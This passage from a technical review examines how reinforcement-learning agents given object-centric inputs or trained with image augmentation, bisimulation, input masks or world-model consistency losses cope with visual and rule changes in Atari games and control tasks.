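The four image-based inputs match or beat pixels in most games. The clearest exceptions are Amidar, where all four score lower than pixels, and Bank Heist, where object masks score lower. In a twelfth game, Skiing, the pixel and mask agents all scored within 2 per cent of one another, though the researchers had to rewrite the game's reward for training.

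Planes have the most convincing lead over pixels. The scores above come from tests in which the emulator never repeated an action at random. When Blüml and colleagues switched random repeats back on, planes still scored higher than pixels, with 371 to 148 in Breakout and 1,557 to 745 in Space Invaders. The other inputs had less stable leads, and in Space Invaders object masks fell to 688 and class masks to 554, both below pixels.

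Planes and class masks both encode each object's type, but agents scored 7,188 in Ms. Pac-Man with planes and 4,549 with class masks, so the format evidently matters as well as the information. A filter can respond to one type of object using one plane, but with class masks it has to distinguish shades of grey, and overlapping boxes can hide the types altogether.

Agents given the vector do well in Boxing, Pong, Bowling and Freeway but fall far behind in five other games. Blüml and colleagues attribute the weak results to excessive compression, which they say makes spatial relations hard to learn. That is plausible, but the vector agents also saw two frames instead of four and could not benefit from convolutional filters in the same way, so the comparison does not show how much compression alone matters.

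Scores on Frostbite depend heavily on the training method. PPO agents scored no more than 63 points with any of the six inputs, while a DQN agent in the same paper scored 2,409 from pixels. PPO failed to learn the game even with the object masks that helped Davidson and Lake's Rainbow agents.

### How to fly along an invisible river

In Riverraid, the player flies a jet up a river, shoots at ships and helicopters, and crashes if the jet touches a bank. The banks are background, so the masks and input planes leave them out. Agents with these inputs still scored slightly higher than agents given pixels.

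They could do this because the river follows the same course in every game. Blüml and colleagues explain that an agent can learn this course by playing. Early in training, it crashes into banks it cannot see, and each crash makes the moves that led to it less likely in similar situations. Since the agent sees only the last four frames, it can't count how far it has flown. It probably recognises its place from the ships, helicopters and fuel depots. Many of them are also in the water, so the agent can partly tell from their positions where it is safe to fly.

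The same reasoning applies to the missing walls in Ms. Pac-Man. No agent got past the first maze in training, so the walls were always in the same places and the agent could tell from its own position which turns were open. An agent that has memorised a map this way cannot see that the map has changed, and the masked agents' scores dropped sharply when the researchers straightened the river.

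## Object-centric agents under visual changes and under rule changes

Blüml and colleagues tested their 2025 agents on 21 altered games, including the straightened river, without training them further on the variants. Apart from the vector agents, the agents differ in little besides their input, so a consistent gap between two of them on the same variant probably comes from the input. Comparisons with the vector agents are less conclusive, because their network and number of frames also differed.

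Blüml and colleagues ran all the tests twice, once with random action repeats and once without. The scores below come from the tests without repeats unless noted.

### New colours, same game

Each cell in this table gives the score on the original game, then the score on the variant:

| Visual change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
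| Boxing, one fighter red and one blue | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 97 → 97 | 99 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| Riverraid, second colour set | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 8,160 → 8,164 | 7,954 → 7,995 | 3,934 → 3,583 |
| Breakout, redder paddle and ball | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 271 → 289 | 380 → 374 | 49 → 47 |
| Freeway, black cars | 32 → 23 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 33 | 32 → 33 | 33 → 33 | 30 → 30 |

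The pixel agents went from winning their bouts by 96 points to losing them by 2, and their Riverraid score fell to a twentieth of what it had been. Agents with binary masks, class masks or planes scored about the same as before in all four games.

The result for those three inputs was almost guaranteed, because a new colour doesn't change the input as long as the detector still finds the objects and assigns them the same types. In that case, a difference such as 99 versus 96 is due to chance.

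Object masks remove the background but keep each object's shade of grey, so they isolate the effect of that change. Agents with these masks lost a fifth of their score in Boxing and nearly half in Breakout. In Freeway they did no better against the black cars than the pixel agents. So in these three games, removing the background gave only part of the protection, and discarding the objects' appearance gave the rest. In Riverraid, however, the agents lost only 3 per cent, even though the masks still show the new shades.

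Pixel agents can cope with some new colours. When all the bricks in Breakout turned red, they scored 306, slightly more than on the original. In Riverraid, they scored 5,759 points with one changed colour set but fewer than 500 with two others. The pixel input is greyscale, so the first set may have been easier because it is closer in brightness to the original colours.

### Warriors redrawn as pigs

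In Amidar, the player tries to visit every part of a grid while avoiding enemy warriors. One variant redraws the warriors as pigs without changing the rules. The pixel agents scored 565 on the original and 555 on the variant. The agents with planes fell from 526 to 108, and scored 108 again in the tests with random repeats, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

The detector probably drew its boxes in the right places but gave the pigs the wrong type. If it had missed the pigs, they would have been absent from the binary masks too, and agents that couldn't see their enemies should have run into them. But the agents with binary masks scored 531, slightly above their original 520.

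The remaining possible explanation is how the software classifies the pigs. Planes give each type of object its own image. If the software counts a pig as a new type, the pigs appear in an image that was blank during training, and the warriors' usual image goes blank. A policy that had learned to avoid whatever appears in the warriors' image would then move as if the grid were empty. The change would be milder with class masks, which would show the pigs as boxes of an unfamiliar shade within the one familiar image, and agents with class masks did not lose points.

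A second Amidar variant, which redraws the player as a paint roller, fits this explanation. The agents with planes scored 527, showing no drop, presumably because the roller still counts as "the player" and so stays in the same plane. The pixel agents dropped to 150, though they had coped with the pigs. Checking which plane the pigs end up in would show whether the explanation is correct.

One remedy would be to sort objects by what they do, with a single plane for everything that kills the player on contact, such as warriors and pigs. But defining these types requires knowledge of the game, and a type that is right under one set of rules can be wrong under another.

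### Stopped cars in Freeway

The next table covers changes to the rules and to the layout:

| Change | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Class masks | Planes | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars stopped (rules) | 32 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 32 → 5 | 33 → 8 | 30 → 0 |
| Freeway, cars stop and start (rules) | 32 → 12 | 33 → 11 | 33 → 11 | 32 → 13 | 33 → 13 | 30 → 7 |
| Pong, Lazy Enemy (rules) | 21 → −4 | 21 → 20 | 21 → 11 | 21 → 8 | 21 → 12 | 21 → −21 |
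| Riverraid, straight river (layout) | 7,849 → 6,689 | 7,939 → 2,904 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 8,160 → 2,833 | 7,954 → 2,932 | 3,934 → 3,063 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze (layout) | 3,174 → 168 | 5,880 → 435 | 4,833 → 426 | 4,549 → 384 | 7,188 → 264 | 1,697 → 73 |

In this version of Freeway, the cars are parked at the edge of the screen, out of the chicken's way. With every type of input, agents made at least 30 crossings per game on the original road but at most 8 on the empty one. Agents given object masks, binary masks or the vector didn't cross the empty road at all.

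Results for the other three inputs varied widely between runs. For planes, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0 to 20, so the agent probably crossed many times in some runs and never in others. Three runs per input are too few to conclude that planes are better than binary masks here.

Pixel agents trained by other methods had mixed results. With the traffic stopped, a DQN agent's score fell from 27 to 9, but a C51 agent's fell only from 34 to 33. In the tests with random repeats, C51 rose from 33 to 38.5 and M-DQN from 33 to 40, as one would expect with no traffic to dodge. The DQN and C51 agents came from another project, so their training may have differed in more than the algorithm. Still, pixel agents can evidently learn a policy that works on an empty road, though not every training run produces one.

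When the cars stopped and started, every input also gained between six and nine crossings once the emulator sometimes repeated the previous action at random. This is possibly because an agent facing a stationary car steps forward and back, and an accidental extra step forward can take it past the point where it was stuck. Repeating the previous action doesn't help an agent that is standing still, which could be why binary masks scored 0 on the fully stopped road in both sets of tests.

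In another apparent rule change, one Frostbite variant holds the ice floes still, which makes the game much easier. PPO never learned Frostbite well enough for a useful comparison of inputs. Agents that had learned the game did far worse on this variant, with C51 dropping from 3,613 points to 0 and DQN from 2,409 to 41.

### Riverbanks that the masks leave out

Straightening the river is a layout change that an agent can handle if it sees the banks, because a river without splits or bends is easier to fly. The pixel agents kept 85 per cent of their score, and with random repeats they did slightly better on the straight river than on the original. The DQN agent's score rose from 8,987 to 13,066.

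The agents with masks or planes kept between 33 and 37 per cent of their original scores. They could not see the banks, and the course they had learned was gone. With each of the five object-centric inputs, agents ended up with between 2,705 and 3,063 points, which suggests that they crashed at about the same place, perhaps where the old course first led into the new bank. The vector agents kept 78 per cent only because they had scored so little to begin with.

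The change had made previously dispensable information important, and the scores on the original game had given no warning of it.

However, agents that can see the layout may still fail when it changes. The pixel agents had the walls of Ms. Pac-Man on their screens, but their score fell from 3,174 points to 168 in the second maze. In two further mazes, agents scored below 700 with every type of input. Training probably explains the difference from Riverraid. The river widens, narrows and splits on every flight, so training rewards a pixel agent for steering away from visible banks. The Ms. Pac-Man agents trained in a single maze and could memorise its turns whether or not the walls were on the screen.

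Two other layout changes did little harm. In Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through a series of maze-like cities. Shuffling the order of the cities left the agents' scores within 3 per cent of the originals for every tested input, and the agents may have already met most of these cities in training. In Bowling, starting the player closer to the pins made almost no difference.

Moving the shields in Space Invaders gave less consistent results. A shift of one pixel more than doubled the score with planes, from 988 to 2,171, while a shift of three pixels cut the score with class masks from 802 to 318. With random repeats, the one-pixel shift raised the score with planes much less, from 1,557 to 1,787. Without random repeats, an agent can make the same unlucky sequence of moves game after game, and any tiny change may break the pattern.

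An agent could also receive the objects and the full picture together. In their 2026 journal article on object channels, Blüml and colleagues report that object planes substantially improve zero-shot robustness, and that adding them to raw pixels makes agents more robust than pixels alone. The combined input keeps the riverbanks in view, but it loses the guarantee that binary masks offer against new colours, because a policy may learn to use the colours in the picture. Agents often seem to rely on the easier input, though. In the Frostbite experiments by Davidson and Lake, agents with both inputs had learned to depend on the masks.

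### Object masks against the Lazy Enemy

Object-centric inputs helped with more than changes in appearance, since they also improved results on Lazy Enemy, a variant that looks the same as ordinary Pong apart from the opponent's movements. Agents with object masks won by 20 points, compared with 21 on the original, while pixel agents lost by 4. Agents with binary masks, class masks or planes also won, by smaller margins.

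The ranking of the masks is unreliable. With random repeats, object masks dropped to 12 points and planes rose to 17. Binary masks had a confidence interval from −2 to 20 in the first set of tests, so the agent probably learned to follow the ball in some training runs but not in others. All four image-based object inputs beat pixels in both sets of tests.

It is unclear why they did. The masks keep the opponent's paddle, so every agent could have learned the shortcut of steering by it. Binary masks probably remove the ball's flicker, which might be the reason, but object masks preserve the flicker and did best in the tests without repeats. Removing the background may make the tiny ball easier for the network to detect early in training, before it comes to rely on a particular cue. That would be consistent with all four results, but nobody has tested it.

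The vector agents, which had the most abstract input, did worst. They lost every point and finished slightly below a random player. Their input gives the heights of the ball and the opponent as two numbers that are almost always equal, and nothing in the format marks the ball as more important. A policy that receives clean, labelled objects can therefore still rely on the wrong one.

The training method matters here too. Without random repeats, the C51 agent, which played from pixels, still won the modified game by 18 points. With repeats, its lead shrank from nearly 11 points on the original game to about 1 on the modified one.

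### Measuring positions from the player

The vector gives each object's position on the screen. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is a bad way to describe a game, because decisions usually depend on where objects are relative to one another. An agent that has learned to collect a cauldron five pixels to its right on one platform has to learn this again on the next, where the coordinates are different.

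Their remedy is a subtraction. They choose one object as the anchor, usually the player, and replace every position p with p − p_anchor. Velocities get the same treatment. If the whole scene then moves across the screen by some distance b, the input stays the same:

(p + b) − (p_anchor + b) = p − p_anchor.

Derstroff and colleagues tested this with two kinds of policy network. The first was a plain network that takes the objects as one long list. The second was a transformer, which takes each object as a separate entry, exchanges information between entries, and accepts any number of objects in any order. They trained all the agents with PPO for 40 million frames, with five runs each, on 13 Atari games. They then changed ten of the games with HackAtari and, in a separate test, shifted the picture or the coordinates.

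| Test | Pixels | List, absolute | Transformer, absolute | List, relative | Transformer, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, shifted scene | 88% | 44% | 50% | 5% | about 1% |
| Average loss, HackAtari variants | 7% | 62% | 30% | 7% | 4% |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 32 → 32 | 31 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 32 → 32 | 32 → 32 |
| Pong, invisible opponent | 17 → 17 | 18 → −19 | 18 → −20 | 18 → 18 | 13 → 14 |
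| Breakout, added gravity | 205 → 185 | 131 → 155 | 323 → 273 | 193 → 213 | 330 → 277 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 3,907 → 466 | 2,399 → 128 | 217 → 413 | 3,643 → 241 | 2,449 → 214 |

Shifting the scene, a visual change, roughly halved the average performance of agents that received absolute object positions, even though they had perfect detection and no background to distract them. Relative positions remove this weakness because they don't change when the whole scene shifts, just as binary masks remove the weakness to colour because they contain no colour information.

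The averages understate some of the performance loss because they measure scores relative to the lowest possible score, not a random player's score. When the picture shifted in Boxing, the pixel agents' score fell from 92 to 11. The lowest possible score is −100, so they kept 111 of 192 points, or 58 per cent. A random player scores about zero in Boxing, and relative to that baseline the agents kept about 12 per cent.

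An object list also has a weakness that images lack, because a network can come to depend on the list's order. When Derstroff and colleagues shuffled the list without changing the game, the plain networks lost 85 to 93 per cent of their performance, whether they used relative or absolute positions. The transformers were unaffected, since they ignore the order.

When the rules of Freeway were changed so that the cars stopped, agents with relative positions crossed the road as often as in the original game, while agents with absolute positions mostly failed. The absolute transformer averaged 8 with a standard deviation of 16, which is what one run at 40 and four at 0 would produce. Both kinds of agent receive the same objects, and either position can be calculated from the other if the player's own position is known. But training finds a rule that works everywhere more easily with relative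 positions, because "go unless a car is close" is a single pattern in relative positions and a different pattern for each lane in absolute ones.

The pixel agents crossed the stopped road too, which seems to contradict their collapse in the 2025 tests, but the variants may differ. The 2025 description has the cars parked at the edge of the screen, while the 2026 variant is labelled "tunnel", which may mean a different arrangement. The Pong variant here makes the opponent invisible, which is a visual change, so its scores don't show how these agents would do against the Lazy Enemy. It is also unclear why the pixel agents kept 17 points with the invisible opponent when similar agents in earlier experiments dropped to the level of a random player. The ball and the opponent's paddle are such good substitutes for each other that small differences in training could determine which one agents rely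 on.

Adding gravity to Breakout changes the game's dynamics, but performance did not collapse for any of the five agents. The differences are smaller than the variation between runs. An agent that keeps its paddle under the ball can correct for a slightly curved path while the ball moves, so a modest change in physics does not necessarily make an ordinary policy fail.

Relative positions did nothing for the new maze in Ms. Pac-Man. The relative transformer lost 91 per cent of its score there, against an average of 4 per cent over the ten variants. The two figures are compatible because the average is an interquartile mean, which drops the worst results along with the best. (The absolute transformer's rise from 217 to 413 means little, as it had barely learned the original game.)

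Discarding absolute positions can also reduce performance. In ordinary Pong, the relative transformer won by 13 points on average and the absolute one by 18, and Derstroff and colleagues suspect that the missing information explains the gap. In Amidar, the relative transformer scored 195, while the pixel agents scored 578. It kept 97 per cent of its score when the warriors became pigs, but this robustness is of limited use when the agent plays so poorly to begin with.

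Someone also has to choose the anchor. Derstroff and colleagues tested this choice in Tag, a game they built in which the player chases one moving target among several distractors. With the player as anchor, the relative transformer made about 22 catches in 500 steps, compared with 1.4 when the anchor was a fixed landmark and 0.7 when it was a distractor. The absolute transformer made 1.8. With the player as anchor, the number of catches hardly changed when the researchers removed the five distractors or increased them to ten. In KAGE-Bench, by contrast, seven copies of the player were enough to make a pixel agent fail. Agents in Tag receive a label for each object, while a pixel agent has to identify objects from the image.

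### Taking a concept out of an agent

The decision-tree agents that exposed the Pong shortcut are called SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents). Their design lets people intervene more directly than the other object-centric agents do.

A SCoBot's decision tree receives only the properties of objects and the relations between those objects, so a person can see which relations led to each move.

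If a reader finds that the decision tree repeatedly tests the distance between the two paddles, they can delete that relation, or delete the opponent from the list of objects, which removes every relation that involves it. The agent then trains again without the deleted concept. Delfosse and colleagues used this method to obtain Pong agents that played equally well whether or not the opponent was visible. To do the same with a pixel agent, someone would first have to discover that the opponent's paddle was the problem and then paint it out of every image.

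The method depends on a reader who knows the game well enough to recognise a bad cue. It also gets harder as the number of objects grows, because three objects form three pairs but twenty form 190, and each pair may have several relations. The agent also can't recover a deleted concept. In Pong, an agent that never sees its opponent can't aim for the open side of the table. If a rule change made aiming essential, the edited agent would have the same problem as the masked agents over the straight river.

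In the study of simplified games, SCoBots lost less than 30 per cent of their performance in 9 of 15 games and had larger losses in the other six. This is a good result compared with the pixel agents, whose performance collapsed. But a readable policy can still contain a shortcut, which remains until someone inspects the policy for it.

### When the objects come from a camera

Robots lack the near-perfect detection of the Atari experiments, and new lighting or colours can cause errors before the policy receives anything.

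SegDAC, Brown and Berseth's method for turning image segments into tokens, addresses this situation in robot manipulation. To withstand a visual change, it needs the segmentation model to keep finding the cube and the robot arm, and it needs the token for the cube to stay similar. A binary mask contains no colour or texture, so it meets the second requirement as long as the box is right. A token that describes a segment's appearance can change with the lighting, and the policy then has to tolerate the difference.

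Unlike a white box, the token can encode what an object is, and it doesn't require anyone to write a list of object types in advance. A fixed list can go wrong, as it did with the pigs in Amidar. But the near-perfect scores on recoloured Atari games don't predict how well these methods will work on robots.

### How much the Atari results say about rules

Blüml and colleagues concluded in 2025 that masks reduce visual distraction but leave agents sensitive to changes in game logic. The claim about visual distraction is well supported for changes in colour and redrawn sprites, as long as the detector and its object types still work. It does not hold for every visual change, because a small shift in the picture impaired agents that used absolute positions.

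There is less evidence for the second half than the number of variants suggests. Most of the collapses outside the visual tests happened in new mazes or on the straight river, which are layout changes. Excluding Frostbite, only three of the 21 variants change the dynamics. Two are versions of Freeway, and the third is the Lazy Enemy, where masks and planes helped. The Freeway results depended on the training algorithm in one study and on the choice of coordinates in the other.

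These three rule changes are also compatible, meaning that some policy that plays the original well would still work. An input can help with a compatible change by making that policy easier to learn, as relative positions seem to have done in Freeway. None of the 21 variants tests a change that requires new behaviour. If the joystick's up and down were swapped without any sign on the screen, for example, the reasoning about the two-button game would apply to pixels, masks and vectors alike.

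## Training that reduces sensitivity to visual distractions

An object-centric input removes distracting detail before it reaches the policy, but it depends on a detector. Other methods give the agent the full image and train it to be less sensitive to irrelevant details. Researchers edit the training images, train an encoder to produce similar representations for similar situations, have the network learn a mask over its inputs, or train it to predict the same future from different images.

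Each method needs a way to determine which visual details don't matter. When training uses edited images, the researcher decides this by choosing the edits. Most other methods rely on the rewards and dynamics of the training game, which becomes a problem if the rules later change.

### Editing the training images

Image augmentation makes random changes to the training images but leaves the actions and rewards alone. The mildest common edit is a random shift, which moves the whole picture by a few pixels. Stronger edits include random convolution, which passes the image through a filter with random weights and so distorts its colours and textures. Random overlay blends in an unrelated photograph:

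edited image = (1 − δ) × game image + δ × photograph.

With δ = 0.5, half of each pixel's value comes from the photograph.

An edit is safe only if it doesn't change the value of any action. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, write this condition as Q(τ(s), a) = Q(s, a), where τ(s) is the edited version of situation s and Q is the discounted reward the agent can expect after action a. Recolouring a fighter in Boxing meets this condition, but recolouring the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man does not, because their colour shows whether they are safe to eat.

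Two methods from 2020, RAD and DrQ, made augmentation popular in reinforcement learning. RAD compared a range of image edits, and DrQ built random shifts into algorithms that learn action values. Small crops and shifts helped agents learn from less experience. Stronger edits, which should protect against a wider range of visual changes, often slowed learning or made it fail.

### Why strong edits destabilise value learning

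Written as a formula, the target that DQN and related algorithms train towards is

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the next action a′. RAD and DrQ edit both s and s′, so the target depends on which random edit s′ happens to receive. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the network values the clean next image at 10. The target is then 10.9. If one overlay lowers the network's estimate to 8 and another raises it to 12, the target swings between 8.92 and 12.88, although nothing in the game has changed. These targets train the same network that produces later targets, so the errors can build up.

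A second problem, according to Hansen and colleagues, is that edited images can spoil the network's value estimates for clean ones. Learning to play from clean images is already hard, and if the network can't fit the edited images well, they dominate its updates. The researchers compared fully trained DrQ agents' value estimates for the same images before and after editing. Random convolution and random overlay caused large differences, and even the small shifts that the agents had trained with caused some.

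Their method, SVEA, calculates the target from the clean next image only. It then trains the network on a clean and an edited copy of the current image, with the same target for both. Leaving aside the weights on the two terms, the loss is

[Q(s, a) − y]² + [Q(τ(s), a) − y]².

If the target is 10.9 and the network's estimates are 10.5 for the clean copy and 8 for the edited one, the squared errors are 0.16 and 8.41. Training therefore mainly moves the estimate for the edited copy towards a target that the edits don't affect. If the algorithm has a separate policy network, SVEA trains that network on clean images only. The policy still benefits from the edits because it shares its image encoder with the value network. SVEA adds no parameters and no extra prediction task.

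Park and colleagues included SVEA in the comparison described earlier. It averaged 726 on the Control Suite and 83 on the robot-arm tasks, compared with 626 and 41 for DrQ-v2, a later version of DrQ that uses only small shifts. Strong edits did not always slow learning. SVEA needed 640 episodes to reach a fixed level of performance on the Control Suite, while DrQ-v2 needed 895. On the robot-arm tasks, SVEA was slower, needing 1,780 episodes compared with 1,365 for DrQ-v2.

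In KAGE-Bench's platform game, by contrast, DrQ and SVEA succeeded only about 1 per cent of the time, even on the training picture. So did PPO agents trained on randomly cropped and resized images. Cherepanov and colleagues suspect that moving the picture around destroys the exact screen positions that a player needs to time a jump. The PPO results support this, because PPO agents trained with patches of random colour, which leave everything in place, succeeded every time on the training picture. DrQ and SVEA are weaker evidence because they also use a different learning algorithm from PPO.

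The colour patches raised success from 6 to 34 per cent when seven lookalike shapes surrounded the player, and from 4 to 23 per cent when four lamps were added. When the hues were rotated, success rose only from 1 to 3 per cent. Researchers who don't know what the new picture will look like can't be sure that the edit they choose will help.

### Encoding situations by their consequences

*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* introduces Deep Bisimulation for Control, which uses rewards to identify the details that matter. This method is a practical version of the bisimulation idea described earlier, and it trains an encoder to give similar vectors to situations with similar consequences.

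The program picks two moments, i and j, from stored play, and the encoder turns their images into vectors z_i and z_j. A second network, P̂, predicts a distribution over the next vector from the current vector and the action. The encoder's loss is

J = ( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W₂(P̂_i, P̂_j) )².

The first term adds up the differences between the entries of the two vectors. The second is the difference in reward. W₂, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far apart the two predictions are. For two bell curves of the same shape, it is the distance between their centres. Minimising J makes the distance between the vectors equal the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predictions.

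Suppose two images of a walking robot have rewards of 0.9 and 0.4, and the predictions of what follows them are 2 apart. With γ = 0.99, the images' vectors should be 0.5 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.48 apart. If they are only 1 apart, the loss is about 2.2 and training moves them further apart. Two images that differ only in their clouds have the same reward, so once their predictions also match, their vectors should be 0 apart and training moves them together.

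A bisimulation encoder discards information that affects neither current nor future rewards. In a driving simulator, it learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day. It should still keep a distant car, which doesn't affect the reward yet but may soon. An encoder trained to reconstruct the image has to keep the clouds, because omitting them would make the reconstruction wrong.

The loss can only merge images that occur in training. If every training image has the same plain background, no two images differ in background alone, so the loss doesn't train the encoder to ignore backgrounds. This may explain a mixed result in the comparison by Park and colleagues, whose agents trained on clean scenes. HRSSM, which adds a bisimulation loss to DreamerV3, scored 663 on the Control Suite, slightly above DreamerV3's 635. On the robot-arm tasks it scored 45, below DreamerV3's 64, and it learned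 more slowly on both sets of tasks. Edited images can supply the missing pairs. When an edit satisfies the condition on Q-values, the original and edited images in effect show the network the same situation.

Bisimulation encoders can also keep some of the noise they are supposed to drop. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) tests them in a two-dimensional maze with five extra inputs of random noise. The encoders retained noise that was correlated from one step to the next, which the paper attributes to the network that predicts the next vector. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. If the noise is new at each step, it doesn't affect the prediction, so the target distance between two vectors that differ only in noise is 0. If 95 per cent of a difference in noise carries over to the next step, the target distance is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94 per cent, of the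 current distance, so each update removes only a little of the noise. Video backgrounds are also correlated from one step to the next, because each frame resembles the one before.

### A mask trained by the reward alone

Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, do without an extra loss. Their agents receive lists of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, instead of images. Each number x_i has its own adjustable parameter θ_i, and the network receives

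σ(θ_i) · x_i, where σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

The weight σ(θ_i) lies between 0 and 1, starts at 0.5 and is the same in every situation. It is trained with the rest of the network on the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, so the method adds only one parameter per input.

Senapati and Hanna added 40 irrelevant numbers to the agent's input in each of 12 tasks from the Control Suite. Half were random noise, and the other half were calculated from the agent's action but had no effect on the task. These numbers lowered the performance of PPO and two algorithms for continuous control, SAC and TD3. With the mask, all three performed much closer to agents that received only the relevant numbers. The SAC and TD3 tests also used newly drawn noise ranges and formulas, so these agents coped with irrelevant inputs that behaved somewhat differently from those in training.

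Senapati and Hanna analyse a simple case that shows why a network may need help to ignore useless inputs. The network has to learn Y = mX + c but also receives an irrelevant number D, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Because D averages one half, it can substitute for part of the constant c. The network therefore gives D some weight early in training and has to unlearn it later, which slows learning even with unlimited data.

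With the mask, the prediction is w₀ + w₁σ(θ₁)X + w₂σ(θ₂)D. Training lowers D's mask parameter θ₂ whenever

w₂ · [ w₀/2 + w₂σ(θ₂)/3 − c/2 ] > 0.

Early in training, this expression can be negative, which opens the mask further. But once w₀ has reached its best value for the current w₂, which is c − w₂σ(θ₂)/2, the expression simplifies to w₂²σ(θ₂)/12. This is positive as long as D has nonzero weight, so training then closes the mask.

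The mask's weights separated less clearly on harder tasks. Nearly all of them moved close to 0 or 1 on a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target, but they stayed in between on a difficult swimming task. SAC and similar algorithms train both a policy and a value network, and the mask can be trained using the training signal from either one. When Senapati and Hanna used both signals to train the same mask, the agents scored almost nothing.

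A fixed mask would not suit most images, because relevant objects move. In Pong, for example, the ball can be anywhere, so no pixel is always irrelevant. MaDi, a method from 2023, calculates a new mask for each observation and learns to do so from the value network's loss alone. Senapati and Hanna found that their fixed mask matched MaDi when the agent was trained with TD3 and beat it with SAC, but they compared the two only on lists of numbers, where the irrelevant entries never change places.

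### Predicting the same future from different pictures

Some agents plan with a world model, a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. TD-MPC2 encodes the current image as a vector, uses the model to predict where different series of actions would lead, and takes the first action of the best series it finds. An unfamiliar image can distort the starting vector, and the error can then grow because each prediction builds on the previous one. Plans in these experiments are three steps long, so an error that grew by half at every step would end up more than three times as large.

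VIGOR, the method of Park and colleagues, trains TD-MPC2 to make the same predictions despite the distortion. They call this latent consistency, where "latent" refers to the encoder's vectors and not to the environment's latent state. Half of the images in each training batch receive only a small random shift. The other half receive a shift and then an overlaid photograph. The world model starts from these images and predicts several steps ahead, and at each step h the loss is

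‖ẑ_{t+h} − z_{t+h}‖²,

where ẑ is the predicted vector and z is the encoding of the actual later image after only a small shift. As in SVEA, the strong edit affects the input but never the target. A second loss encourages the encoder to give a lightly edited frame and its strongly edited version vectors that point in the same direction.

VIGOR averaged 778 on the altered Control Suite tasks and 132 on the robot-arm tasks, compared with 599 and 40 for plain TD-MPC2. The next-best method, SRM, which removes random frequency bands from the training images, averaged 752 on the Control Suite tasks and 92 on the robot-arm tasks. VIGOR's lead over SRM on the robot-arm tasks shrinks from 44 to 16 per cent when measured by the interquartile mean, so it depends partly on some very high scores. Adding VIGOR's losses to DreamerV3 raised its average from 635 to 768 on the Control Suite tasks and from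 64 to 98 on the robot-arm tasks, which shows that the method can help more than one kind of world model.

Park and colleagues also removed parts of VIGOR and repeated the tests on two tasks from each set:

| Version | Control Suite, share of full score | Robot arm, share of full score |
|---|---|---|
| Small shifts only | 83% | 47% |
| Strong edits on every image, no shifts | 48% | 62% |
| Shifts and strong edits on every image | 62% | 79% |
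| No prediction loss | 89% | 46% |
| No encoder loss | 93% | 88% |
| Neither loss | 76% | 33% |

On the Control Suite, applying strong edits to every image worked worse than using none, much as it did in the value-learning methods before SVEA. On the robot-arm tasks, where the scenes change more drastically, even applying strong edits to every image worked better than small shifts. The prediction loss also mattered far more on these tasks.

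VIGOR's losses seem to work with several strong edits, but the edit still influences which visual changes the agent can handle. Park and colleagues conclude that VIGOR's robustness doesn't depend on which strong edit it uses, because it did well on average with random convolution or SRM's edit in place of photographs. However, their detailed results show that with random convolution, VIGOR coped well with new colours but its score dropped sharply when a video replaced the background.

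VIGOR and every other method in the comparison failed when the camera was rotated. The easier test allowed rotations of up to 27 degrees and the harder one up to 72. None of the training edits simulated a new viewing angle, which changes the apparent shapes of objects and can hide one behind another.

VIGOR needed about as many episodes as TD-MPC2 to learn the original tasks, but preparing the edited images slowed it down. When both trained on the same hardware, VIGOR's score, normalised for each task, was up to 0.37 lower than TD-MPC2's in the first few hours and 0.12 lower after a day.

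### Adjusting the encoder after the change

An agent could often learn from the new images after deployment, but it may not receive any rewards then. PAD, a 2021 method that Park and colleagues describe in their survey, uses an auxiliary task that needs no rewards. The agent practises this task during training and continues to train its encoder on it after deployment. The task could be to predict which action the agent took between two successive images. The correct answer is always available because the agent chose the action itself.

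This is adaptation, so its results are not directly comparable with the zero-shot scores above. It requires extra computation while the agent acts, and the agent has to survive long enough in the unfamiliar scene to collect useful images. VIGOR failed when the camera angle changed. Other methods adapt to a new angle from a small amount of experience, using a network component that learns to shift, rotate or stretch the image.

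A more recent method, ALDA (2025), corrects the encoding without changing the network. According to Park and colleagues' summary, it splits the encoding into separate factors and uses an associative memory to map unfamiliar values back to ones that occurred in training. For example, if a wall in a new shade produced an unfamiliar value, the memory could replace it with the value for a familiar wall. That helps if the new shade is irrelevant but would be a mistake if it carried new information.

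Adapting through the action-prediction task assumes that actions have the same effects as in training. If a game swaps its left and right buttons but keeps the same picture, an agent that presses left will move right. Its prediction network, trained on the old controls, will then predict "right". The program counts this as an error and changes the encoder, even though the encoder was processing the picture correctly. An auxiliary task that depends only on the images, such as recognising which way up a picture is, would avoid this problem, but it would not reveal the swap either.

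### When a new rule makes an ignored detail matter

The gains reported above come from tests with unchanged rules, so they provide little evidence of how well these methods work when the rules change. The Atari experiments with object-centric inputs tested both kinds of change, and the masks protected agents against new colours but not against stopped traffic.

There is no reason to expect these methods to help with new dynamics in general. If a simulated robot became twice as heavy, VIGOR's world model would still predict the movements of the original, lighter robot. Its training makes its predictions agree across different pictures, so it would make much the same wrong prediction whatever the background.

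The methods can also do harm if a new rule makes something relevant that the agent has learned to ignore. For example, the driving agent's encoder disregards the weather, which was correct if rain had no effect on grip in training. If wet roads then double the braking distance, an agent that could see the rain might at least learn to brake earlier. An encoder that maps wet and dry roads to the same vector removes this information, so a visible rule change becomes hidden from the policy.

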